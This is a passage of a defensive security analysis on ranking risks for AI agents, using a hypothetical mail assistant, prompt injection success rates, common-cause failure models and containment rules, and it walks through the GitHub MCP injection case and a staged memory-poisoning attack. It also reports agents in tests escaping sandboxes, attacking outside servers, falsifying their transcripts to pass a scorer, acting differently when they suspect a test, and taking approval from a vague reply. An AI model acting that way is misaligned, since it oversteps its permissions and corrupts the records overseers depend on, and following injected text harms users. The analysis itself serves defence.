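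Two other studies report defences that withstood attacks adapted to them. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attack success rates stayed low when an automated attacker optimised against its guardrail, which screens an agent's input. The guardrail's developers ran that test themselves, with one attack program. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, a defence outside the model called Progent let through 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones. The researchers warn that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. A weak attack seems likely, because a capable attacker could always go back to the standard attack and succeed at least 4.2% of the time.

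The attacker's skill and budget matter as much as the willingness to adapt. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded on 13%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's tracker, 2.3% after 15 attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the strongest attacker was a second copy of Gemini 4 Argon, which succeeded against it in 13% of cases with 150 queries and in 34% with the largest budget. The two tests use different scenarios, so their figures can't be combined to show how success rises with budget, but Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in both.

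Anthropic argues that such tests are designed to favor the attacker. Shade, a tool made by Gray Swan, trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system is set up, and each failed attempt risks detection.

If the mail assistant uses a model that anyone can rent, an attacker doesn't need to practise on the live system. They can build a rough copy, practise on it privately and send only the mail that worked best. Some mails that worked on the copy would fail on the real assistant because its instructions are different, but the operator would still see only one hostile mail and none of the thousands of attempts behind it. The number of hostile mails is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort, and the relevant I1 is the rate for mails that a skilled attacker has already selected.

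### What changes after an update

A company that rents a model often gets a new version every few months. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would have cut the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test from 31.5% to 3.70%. Moving from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would have quadrupled that rate, from 0.93% to 3.70%, while reducing the rate on a graphical interface from 2.25% to 0.54%. Neither move would have required the company to change its own code.

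Minor settings can have a similar effect. Coding attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time when it could reason at length before acting, and 17.44% of the time when it could not. For Opus 5 the difference was small and reversed (0.56% with lengthy reasoning and 0.41% without), so a team that had learned to leave the setting on for safety would have had to check whether it still helped.

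Attack results are safer to compare within one system card than across cards, because the attackers change along with the models. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. The later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to manipulate, or the attacker, Shade, may have improved, since Anthropic says it trains on earlier models before attacking the latest one.

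An update can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An operator who repeated only the injection tests would miss the lower refusal rate.

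The probability of a step that involves no attacker can change just as much between model versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which a model worked inside a weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A fault tree that used the Mythos 5 figure for Mythos 5.2 would overstate the probability of this event more than twelvefold.

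Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the operator's measurement of I1 will be too low. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly concedes that an absence of failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

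For the mail assistant, a new model version changes two steps at once, because the checking model is a copy of the model it checks. If both steps become more likely to fail, the increases multiply. For example, if I1 rises from 5% to 8% and C from 10% to 16%, each grows by 60%, but the chance of a leak per mail grows by 156%, from 0.5% to 1.28%.

### When the checking model makes the same mistake

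The 0.005 also depends on the assumption that the checking model judges actions caused by hostile mails as accurately as it judges other bad actions. But a mail that fools the assistant may contain a convincing reason for sending the document out, and the same reason may lead the checking model to approve the action.

Suppose the checking model misses 10% of bad actions in general but 60% of those that follow from a mail that has fooled the assistant. The chance of a leak per hostile mail is then 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, six times the earlier figure. After 100 independent mails, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%, up from 39%. The stolen-key path, at 2% a month, is now less likely than a leak from a single hostile mail.

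The operator also loses most of its warning, as the blocked attempts it sees fall from nine for every leak to two for every three leaks. The chance that the first mail to fool the assistant causes a leak before any alarm rises from 10% to 60%.

To measure this, a tester has to calculate the checking model's error rate only on attacks that have already fooled the assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) did this in a public contest against a mail assistant much like the invented one. It counted how many submissions made the assistant call its mail-sending tool, and how many did so without being detected. Many attacks triggered the tool but were detected, so the detectors were useful. Dividing the second count by the first gives the probability that belongs next to I1 in the calculation.

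A general test of the checking model would not give this figure, because a check's value can depend on which attacks reach it. Anthropic's coding tests show how large this effect can be. The company added probes that inspect the results of a tool call before the model acts on them. The probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about two thirds, from 0.56% to 0.18%. Against Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once rose from 8 to 11. Successes were rare for both models, so chance may explain part of the difference, but an operator who assumed a two-thirds reduction for both would have greatly overestimated the probes' benefit for Mythos 5.

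### Common-cause failure

Reactor engineers faced this problem long before language models, in the form of common-cause failures, where one cause disables several protections that are supposed to back each other up. If an analyst knows the cause, such as a failure of the cooling pumps' shared power supply, they add it to the fault tree as a basic event. Other shared causes, such as a faulty batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake on both pumps, are harder to list.

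The beta-factor model allows for these without naming them. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components together, and that the rest are independent. If each of two pumps is broken with probability Q, then:

P(both broken) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 1% and independent failures, the probability that both pumps are broken is 0.0001. Even a β of 0.1 raises it to 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108, almost eleven times as high. A third pump would reduce this only to about 0.00100, because the shared causes would disable it too. Adding more copies of the same checking model to the mail assistant would help just as little if they all fail for the same reason.

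The two pumps do the same job, while the assistant and the checking model do different ones, so the formula needs a small change. Let β be the fraction of successful hostile mails that are certain to mislead the checking model too. It misses the others at its ordinary rate of 10%:

P(check fails, given that the assistant obeyed) = β + (1 − β) × 0.10

| β | Checking model misses | Leak per hostile mail | At least one leak in 100 mails |
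|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.005 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.014 | 76% |
| 0.56 | 60% | 0.030 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.050 | 99.4% |

Even a β of 0.2 almost triples the risk from each mail. In the last row, the checking model adds no protection, so the chance of a leak equals the chance that the assistant obeys.

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, which is less reliable for attacks than for pumps because attackers look for ways to make both components fail together. An attacker who knows about the checking model will discard mails that fool only the assistant and keep those that fool both, so β rises as the attacker learns. A value from last year's attacks is therefore a low estimate.

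### How often different models fail together

One remedy is to use a different company's model for the check. This helps less if both models fall for the same attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* found considerable overlap in the tasks on which different models failed. The automated attacker succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 27.73%. If the models had failed independently, that figure would have been at most about 13%. Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, failed on 30.66% of tasks, and the attacker also beat the other six on nine in ten of those. GPT-5.5 therefore failed on at least 90% of the tasks where Sonnet 5 did, compared with 65% of tasks overall.

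This is evidence that the same tasks are easy to attack whatever the model, but not that the same text works on every model, because the attacker optimised the wording for each model separately. In the mail assistant, a single email has to both fool the assistant and produce an action that the checking model will approve.

Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest provides evidence on the wording itself. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15–50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. If a checking model from a different company missed the same share of the actions caused by successful mails, the mail assistant would leak with a probability of 0.0075 to 0.025 per mail, or 53% to 92% after 100 mails. That is lower than the 95% for a checking model that misses 60% of those actions, but higher than the 39% that assumes independence. The comparison is rough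 because Zou's figure covers attacks that make a model obey, while a checking model's mistake is to approve another model's bad action.

Checks that examine different data may be less likely to miss the same attacks. The strongest protection in Anthropic's browser test combined probes on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because they act on different data. With both switched on, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts), and no attacks succeeded against Opus 5.

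These are the card's best results for layered protection, and they support varied checks much more strongly than a second copy of the same model. They do not show that the layers fail independently, because the browser results cover only both layers together. Checking that would require each layer's separate error rate, to see whether the product of the two matches the combined rate. Even with zero successes, up to 2.3% of situations could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter.

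### Ranking with uncertain rates

A team can still use its attack graph if it replaces each single probability with a range. If the operator measured I1 by sending 100 hostile mails and five worked, the 95% range from sampling error alone is about 2% to 11%. The true uncertainty is wider, because a real attacker may be more skilled than the tester and the next version of the model may behave differently.

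Retesting after each update narrows the range again. The operator would need to send about 435 mails to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that I1 had doubled from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. An automated test could do this overnight. The operator should keep the old mails, so that both versions get the same test, and add new ones, since a supplier may have trained the new version on attacks like the old ones. The operator should also repeat the test after changing the assistant's instructions or tools, because the rate depends on those too.

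Once the team has a range for each estimate, it can report only the rankings that hold at every value in those ranges. Suppose I1 is between 1% and 20%, the checking model misses between 10% and 60% of the resulting actions, and the company receives between 10 and 100 different hostile mails a month. If the mails succeed independently, the monthly chance of a leak is between 1% and almost 100%. The stolen-key path, at 2%, falls inside that range, so the team cannot say which of the two ranks higher.

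It can, however, show which measurement would settle the ranking. Even with I1 and the checking model's error rate at their lowest values, 21 different hostile mails a month would give a leak probability just above 2%. If the operator's mail filter already catches several times that number, the mail path comes first whatever the other two rates are. Checking the filter's records might take an afternoon, while a better estimate of I1 would take hundreds of tests. Copies of one mail should count only once, because repeating a wording that never works doesn't make a leak more likely.

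Some rankings hold without any new measurement. O is a choke point, so removing it prevents at least as many leaks as removing I1, at any success rate. The checking model's error rate is very uncertain, but it affects leaks from mails and pages alike, so it doesn't affect whether I1 should come before I2 unless the checking model is better at judging one kind of attack than the other.

That comparison still depends on the values of I1 and I2. If the operator tested 100 hostile pages and two worked, the 95% range for I2 is about 0.2% to 7%, which overlaps the 2% to 11% range for I1. The security review listed I1 as 0.05 and I2 as 0.02, but a team with only these tests should report them as tied.

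However, a list built this way may contain many ties, and AIVSS and the hospital study both showed that a tied list helps little. The cause of a tie is at least known here, and the team can break it by running a further test or choosing the quicker repair. If blocking hostile pages takes one day and blocking hostile emails takes three, a team that cannot rank one risk above the other has a good reason to start with the pages.

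## Paths missing from the graph

Testing can correct the probability of a step only if the step is in the graph. In a conventional network, a path is usually missing because a scanner overlooked a flaw. A deployed AI system can also gain paths after the analyst has finished the graph, when someone connects a new tool, when the system stores text it has read, or when the model takes an action nobody requested.

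### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear risk analysts distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a risk model. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as the behaviour of a reactor's staff in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out.

Analysts leave some causes out deliberately. If an analysis covers equipment failures but excludes earthquakes, its readers know to ask for a separate estimate. Other causes are missing because nobody has thought of them, and no calculation within the model can show how much they matter. Reactors have safety margins and several layers of protection partly because these can help against causes the analysts never considered.

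A path missing from the graph is left out of the ranking rather than placed last. A team that doubts a probability can vary it and see whether the order of repairs changes, but it cannot do this for a step it never listed. Leaving out a path also distorts the ranks of the other findings.

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested reading many risk estimates as lower bounds. This works for total risk but not for ranking repairs, because adding one missing path can reverse the order.

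### Tools and data sources connected at run time

Suppose an employee connects a calendar to the mail assistant after the security review. The calendar tool can invite outside guests and attach documents to the invitation. The checking model does not examine invitations, and the limits on outgoing requests do not apply to them. An attacker can now send a hostile mail that makes the assistant find a confidential document and attach it to an invitation.

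The table assumes 1,000 hostile mails, of which the assistant obeys 50. Once the calendar is available, every attacker uses it.

| Repair | Expected leaks without the calendar | Expected leaks with the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 |
| Checking model never passes a bad action (C) | 0 | 50 |
| No outside addresses allowed (O) | 0 | 50 |
| No confidential documents in the search (S) | 0 | 0 |

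S, C and O were all choke points in the original graph, but only S still is. A team that had chosen O because it was cheaper would now have no protection against this attack.

In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a harmful connection of this kind in the open-source agent OpenClaw. They installed a skill, an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, and described it as a weather lookup tool. Hidden code in the skill read sensitive local files, sent their contents to an outside address and deleted local data. An ordinary question about the weather triggered this code. If an employee added such a skill to the mail assistant, documents could leak even if the assistant never followed instructions in a hostile email or web page.

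AgentLens and similar tools build their graph from an agent's code and configuration before release, so the graph cannot include an add-on that a user installs later. The operator can prevent this omission by allowing only add-ons that its team has already put in the graph. Employees would then have to wait for a review before using a new add-on, and the team would have to repeat the review whenever a supplier changed one.

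### Memory that carries content between sessions

Many agents keep notes about their users and past tasks for later use. The original mail assistant graph assumes that a hostile email does its damage during the task in which the assistant reads it. With memory, the attack can begin in one session and finish weeks later in another that involves no hostile content.

Li and colleagues staged this attack too. The attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a routine maintenance rule. The agent mistook the rule for a user preference and saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command, deleting the folder. A test that ended with the first session would have missed the attack.

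Memory also gives an attacker more attempts per mail. Suppose the mail assistant stores a hostile instruction and follows it in each of its next 20 tasks. If the checking model misses 10% of bad actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 actions gets through is:

1 − 0.90²⁰ = 0.88

The chance of a leak per hostile mail rises from 0.005 to 0.044 (0.05 × 0.88), almost nine times as high. Blocking the sender after the first alarm would not help, because the instruction is already in memory.

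An analyst can add memory to the graph as another source of untrusted text, but this creates a loop because the assistant writes to the memory it later reads. A Bayesian attack graph does not allow loops, so the analyst has to draw a separate copy of the assistant for each session. With five conditions per session, a graph covering 20 sessions has 100 conditions.

### Steps that nobody requested

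Connected tools and memory give an outside attacker more ways in. A model can also create a path without an attacker, by taking a harmful step while pursuing a harmless task. This happened in several incidents in 2026, all during tests of models' hacking ability.

In July, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known software flaws. Its map of the test environment showed no connections between agents or from any agent to the public internet. The map was wrong on both points, because all the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to message each other and reach the internet.

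Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

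Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. METR concludes that they attacked mainly, it appears, to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An operator looking for unrequested steps should therefore include impossible tasks in its tests, such as asking the mail assistant to send a file it has no permission to open.

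An analyst who started from the outcomes that would hurt OpenAI could easily have missed this path, because most of the harm fell on another company. The path was also still missing from the graph after an internal team saw part of it. The team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

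OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards. It later found that giving the models the instructions and software of its public product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The July figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed assistant would behave this way.

Anthropic disclosed later in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. Here too, the map omitted an existing connection.

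The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. A graph of this test could have included every connection and still been incomplete, because it would also have needed a rule that an agent might use its internet access to attack a stranger.

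AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for such behaviour in a simulation before OpenAI released the model. AISI gave the model a security test and watched whether it attacked software outside the test's scope. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. A team that had tested only GPT-5.5 would have had no reason to add this path to its graph.

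The 29.2% rate applies to unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the model could not reach any real systems. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the test explicitly to named local components, and the model still occasionally completed an attack. AISI also warns that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result shows that the path exists, but the model could take it far less often in ordinary use.

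Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes tried to reach its goal through an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

### Component, attacker or both

An analyst who wants to include unrequested steps has to decide how to represent the model in the graph. For a model with Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. An attack graph represents malicious users well because they start outside the system and have a goal, but the model's own actions are harder to place.

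If the model is a component, an unrequested step is a basic event in the fault tree, like the wrong recipient (W). Call it U, and suppose that in one task in 10,000 the mail assistant decides without any hostile instruction to send a confidential document outside the company:

Leak = [((I1 or I2 or U) and S) or W] and C and O

In 100,000 tasks, U happens ten times. The checking model stops nine of these actions on average, so U adds one leak to the 6.9 from attacks and the ten from mistakes. Removing O would prevent all of these leaks. This version is easy to calculate, but the analyst has to think of each unrequested step in advance, and it relies on the assumption that the model stops trying when something blocks it.

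If the model is an attacker, it starts inside the system with all the assistant's permissions and tries another path when one fails. If it made 20 independent attempts to get past the checking model each time U occurred, ten occurrences would lead to an average of 8.8 leaks instead of one. Removing O would no longer guarantee that there were no leaks, because the model might find an exit that the graph does not show.

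The July agents behaved like attackers in this respect. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ones. But it would be wrong to model them as having an outside attacker's goals, because they were trying to pass a test. A graph of only the routes to valuable data could have missed where they went.

The same agents were also components that other agents could direct. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals from each other. One agent recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but another posted a go-ahead signal and set a six-minute deadline.

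The analyst therefore has good reason to treat the model as both. In the graph, each agent needs its own starting point, as an attacker, and a link from every place where another agent could leave text for it. 1,200 agents could have more than 1.4 million one-way links between them. If they share a message board, the analyst can replace those links with one additional node that all the agents can read and write. That node could have represented the July communication, but no one knew it belonged in the graph.

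Treating the model as an attacker also makes most steps inside the system look possible, so the graph becomes less useful for ranking. The fault tree version ranks well but covers only the failures the analyst thinks of. A team could reasonably use the fault tree version to estimate the effect of known behaviours and the attacker version to check whether a repair still works when the model looks for a way around it.

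### Building the graph from recorded runs

Li and colleagues propose Agent-BOM, a graph built largely from what an agent actually did. The name comes from "bill of materials", an inventory of the parts in a product. One layer lists lasting parts, such as the model, its instructions, tools, skills and long-term memory. A second layer records what happened during a run, including the inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links show, for example, which tool an action used or which memory a decision drew on. Labels record where each item came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

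An auditor starts from something suspicious, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the result against a rule. For the deleted folder, the auditor starts from the command that deleted it and traces back to the retrieved memory, then to the earlier session that stored that memory, and finally to the attacker's text. An ordinary log might show only that the agent ran a command.

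Agent-BOM can add all three kinds of missing path because it records the tools an agent used, the memory it read and the steps it took, even if nobody expected them. Li and colleagues tested it on OpenClaw with GPT-5 as the model, using four staged attack scenarios covering ten risk categories from an OWASP list. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four. The researchers knew the attacks beforehand and had written rules for those ten categories, so the test does not show how many unfamiliar attacks it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise in everyday use.

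The main limit of a graph built from recorded runs is that it includes only paths that occurred in those runs. If a path occurs in one run in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded runs do not include it. If a path is absent from all 1,000 runs, its rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 occurrences in 100,000 tasks.

The records also have to be complete and accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge the graph will have gaps if the agent's software does not log how it assembles its input or uses its memory. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the records. In the July incident, agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors. An operator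 should therefore collect the records outside the agent's environment, where the agent has no permission to write.

Someone also has to read the transcripts. METR had around 1,300 very long ones and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI's experience in May shows that even a correct observation is of little use if it never reaches the people who maintain the graph.

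### Searching for unknown routes

A team can look for missing paths before they cause harm by giving a skilled attacker a goal but no route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with SpecterOps. The designers planted no attack path, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still gained the required administrator access in every run they completed. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

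One reason was a mistake in the network's router settings. The designers had intended the models to take over the outer machines before they could reach protected internal services, but the mistake let them reach those services directly. The finished network therefore contained a connection that was not in its design, even though specialists in attack paths had helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its security design.

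The test was easier than an attack on a real company because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, the software lacked recent patches, and no security team was responding. These conditions matter less for finding missing paths than for estimating how often an attack succeeds, because a network's owner can switch off its own defences during a test to see what lies behind them.

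The result also depends on which model searches for paths. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run on Zero Energy, so a team using only this model might have concluded that no path existed.

Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many paths both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 paths, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the paths, there are 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so one is probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all paths are equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same model will tend to miss the same paths, which makes the estimate too low.

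The search also has to continue after it first finds problems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Staff may introduce new ones later, so OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to check that important restrictions still hold. Those agents also need containment, since the July break-in, the access to three organisations and AISI's own incident all began as tests.

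More fundamentally, testers look for outcomes they have already imagined. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its test of GPT-6 Astra. It says spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models is an urgent and open technical question.

### Reserving money for containment

The remaining option is to spend part of the repair budget on measures that do not depend on a particular path. For the mail assistant, these could include an account that expires after each task, an hourly cap on the documents it can open, and a switch that disconnects it from everything. Each would limit some attacks that nobody has listed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC similarly advises removing internet access from systems that do not need it, detecting suspicious activity quickly, and being able to isolate a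 compromised system while essential services keep running.

Ranking by path tends to undervalue these measures. If the graph shows O as the only way out and the team has already closed it, then by this calculation a cap on opened documents prevents no further leaks. The team therefore has to set aside money for them before it ranks the rest.

No formula gives the right amount to reserve, but an operator could estimate it by counting how many of its past incidents and near misses followed a path that was missing from the graph at the time. If three out of ten did, reserving about 30% would be a reasonable start. With only ten incidents, though, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 7% to 65%. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, which are more likely to have followed unknown paths.

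Containment can miss a path just as the graph can, because its designers also have to know where the boundary is. OpenAI had introduced the shared package service partly so that agents would not need to contact public software sites directly. This part of the containment became the agents' main route to the internet. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, so that the failure of one does not open the whole system.

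More containment also makes a system less useful. After the July incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access for the affected research workloads, some of which had relied on a browser or software packages. The mail assistant's operator could also cut off every outside connection, but then the assistant could not send mail to customers or open the web pages that employees ask about.

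## Ranking with the model assumed compromised

Attack graphs and fault trees also rely on the assumption that a fix removes a step completely. A patch usually does: once the operator replaces the library in finding L with a repaired version, nobody can use that flaw, however often they try. But retraining a model or filtering its input usually only makes attacks succeed less often, so the assistant still obeys some hostile mails.

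In the fault tree, a task in which the assistant reads one hostile mail and one hostile page causes a leak with probability 0.0069. Halving I1 changes this to:

(1 − 0.975 × 0.98) × 0.10 = 0.00445

Halving I1 lowers the risk per task by about 35%, while blocking every outside address (O) reduces it to zero. Halving I1 also helps less as attacks continue. After 1,000 such tasks, if they are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 98.8% with I1 halved and 99.9% without. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, makes the same argument against filters that detect injections. He calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security because attackers look for the 1% that gets through.

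### Giving the model's steps a probability of one

An operator can avoid depending on these rates by assuming that an attacker can always turn the model. The analyst gives every model-dependent step a probability of one and ranks only what code and settings decide. For the mail assistant, I1, I2 and C all become certain, which leaves:

Leak = S and O

| Repair | Share of risk removed at the measured rates | Can a compromised model still leak? |
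|---|---|---|
| I1 halved | 35% | Yes |
| Checking model's error rate halved (C) | 50% | Yes |
| Outside mail disconnected | 71% | Yes, through web pages |
| Outside mail and web disconnected | 100% | No |
| S removed | 100% | No |
| O removed | 100% | No |

C was a choke point in the attack graph, but it has no value here because a compromised checking model approves everything. The operator no longer needs to know how many hostile mails arrive, how often the two models fail together or what the next update will change. The ranking also holds if the model takes a harmful step that nobody requested. However, it overstates the risk by design, because it treats a check that stops nine bad actions in ten as if it stopped none.

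The assumption suits attacks better than accidents, because an attacker looks for the input that produces the worst output, while nobody is looking for one when the assistant confuses two clients called Anna. If the wrong recipient (W) also gets a probability of one, the formula for any leak reduces to O alone, and restricting the document search appears useless because the assistant would already be sending every contract to the wrong client. The operator should therefore keep measured rates for mistakes and assume the worst only for steps an attacker can influence.

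### The lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two and toxic flows

Several well-known rules for AI agents work this way. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid the combination that EchoLeak exploited: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He assumes that an attacker will eventually find wording that works, so he does not ask how often the model obeys hostile text. He also observes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the route used to send data out.

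Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design limit. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta uses an email assistant as its example and gives three safe designs, which match the three ways to cut the mail assistant's paths. The assistant can accept mail only from trusted senders, it can work without sensitive data, or it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft. Accepting mail only from colleagues would still leave a gap, since a colleague can forward a hostile message.

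Property [C] makes Meta's Rule of Two broader than Willison's trifecta. If an agent deletes a folder on an attacker's instructions, it sends nothing out, so only the Rule of Two covers the attack. Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the internet and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it gains that access. This is safe because the attack needs the steps in a particular order.

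Toxic flow analysis looks for that order directly. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, describes software that graphs the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then searches for dangerous sequences and scores them, though the announcement gives no scoring formula. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* stresses that every tool in such a sequence may be working as designed.

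| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Toxic flow analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The combination of abilities an agent has | The properties an agent has in one session | Possible sequences of tool calls |
| Main harm | Stolen data | Stolen data and harmful changes | Stolen data and other unwanted actions |
| Response when the danger is present | Avoid the combination | Require approval | Warn the team and score the sequence |

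The graph is the most useful of the three for ranking, because it shows which tool or permission many sequences share. It also has the most to cover, since twenty tools can form more than a million combinations, even ignoring order. The labels keep the work manageable, because the team answers only three questions per tool, 60 in all, and software can search for the combinations. The method was still fairly new in April 2026, when the consultancy Thoughtworks listed it under "Assess" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026).

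### The GitHub case

GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, offers a server that connects AI agents to its service. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker could use this connection to read a developer's private work.

The developer in the demonstration had a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue". The attacker opened one there, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In it, the attacker complained that the developer was not widely recognised and asked the reader to go through all of the developer's repositories and add a section about the developer.

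The developer then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the developer's salary and a plan to move to South America.

| Step | What made it possible | Was it a software bug? |
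|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text reaches the model | Anyone may open an issue on a public repository | No |
| Model follows the text | Models cannot reliably separate instructions from data | No, this step depends on the model |
| Model reads private repositories | The agent works with the developer's full account access | No |
| Model publishes what it read | The agent may open pull requests | No |

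A scanner that checks each component for known flaws would find none. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack uses no bug in the server, and Invariant Labs says GitHub could not solve the problem with a patch to the server alone. The case would probably not appear on a severity list, but the account-wide access would rank high on a path-based list, as S does for the mail assistant.

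Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, prompts the user by default to confirm each tool call. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It recommends a rule in code that stops an agent from using more than one repository per session. An agent that has read the public issue then cannot open a private repository, even if text in the issue leads it to try. The rule also prevents the developer from using the agent to copy a fix between two repositories in one session. The published rule covers only GitHub tools, so an agent that also reads mail or company documents would need further rules.

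### Information-flow control

Forbidding a whole combination of tools can block legitimate uses as well as attacks. The mail assistant's operator wants to stop confidential documents from leaving the organization but still let employees write to customers. Information-flow control makes this distinction by labeling data and restricting where data with a given label may go.

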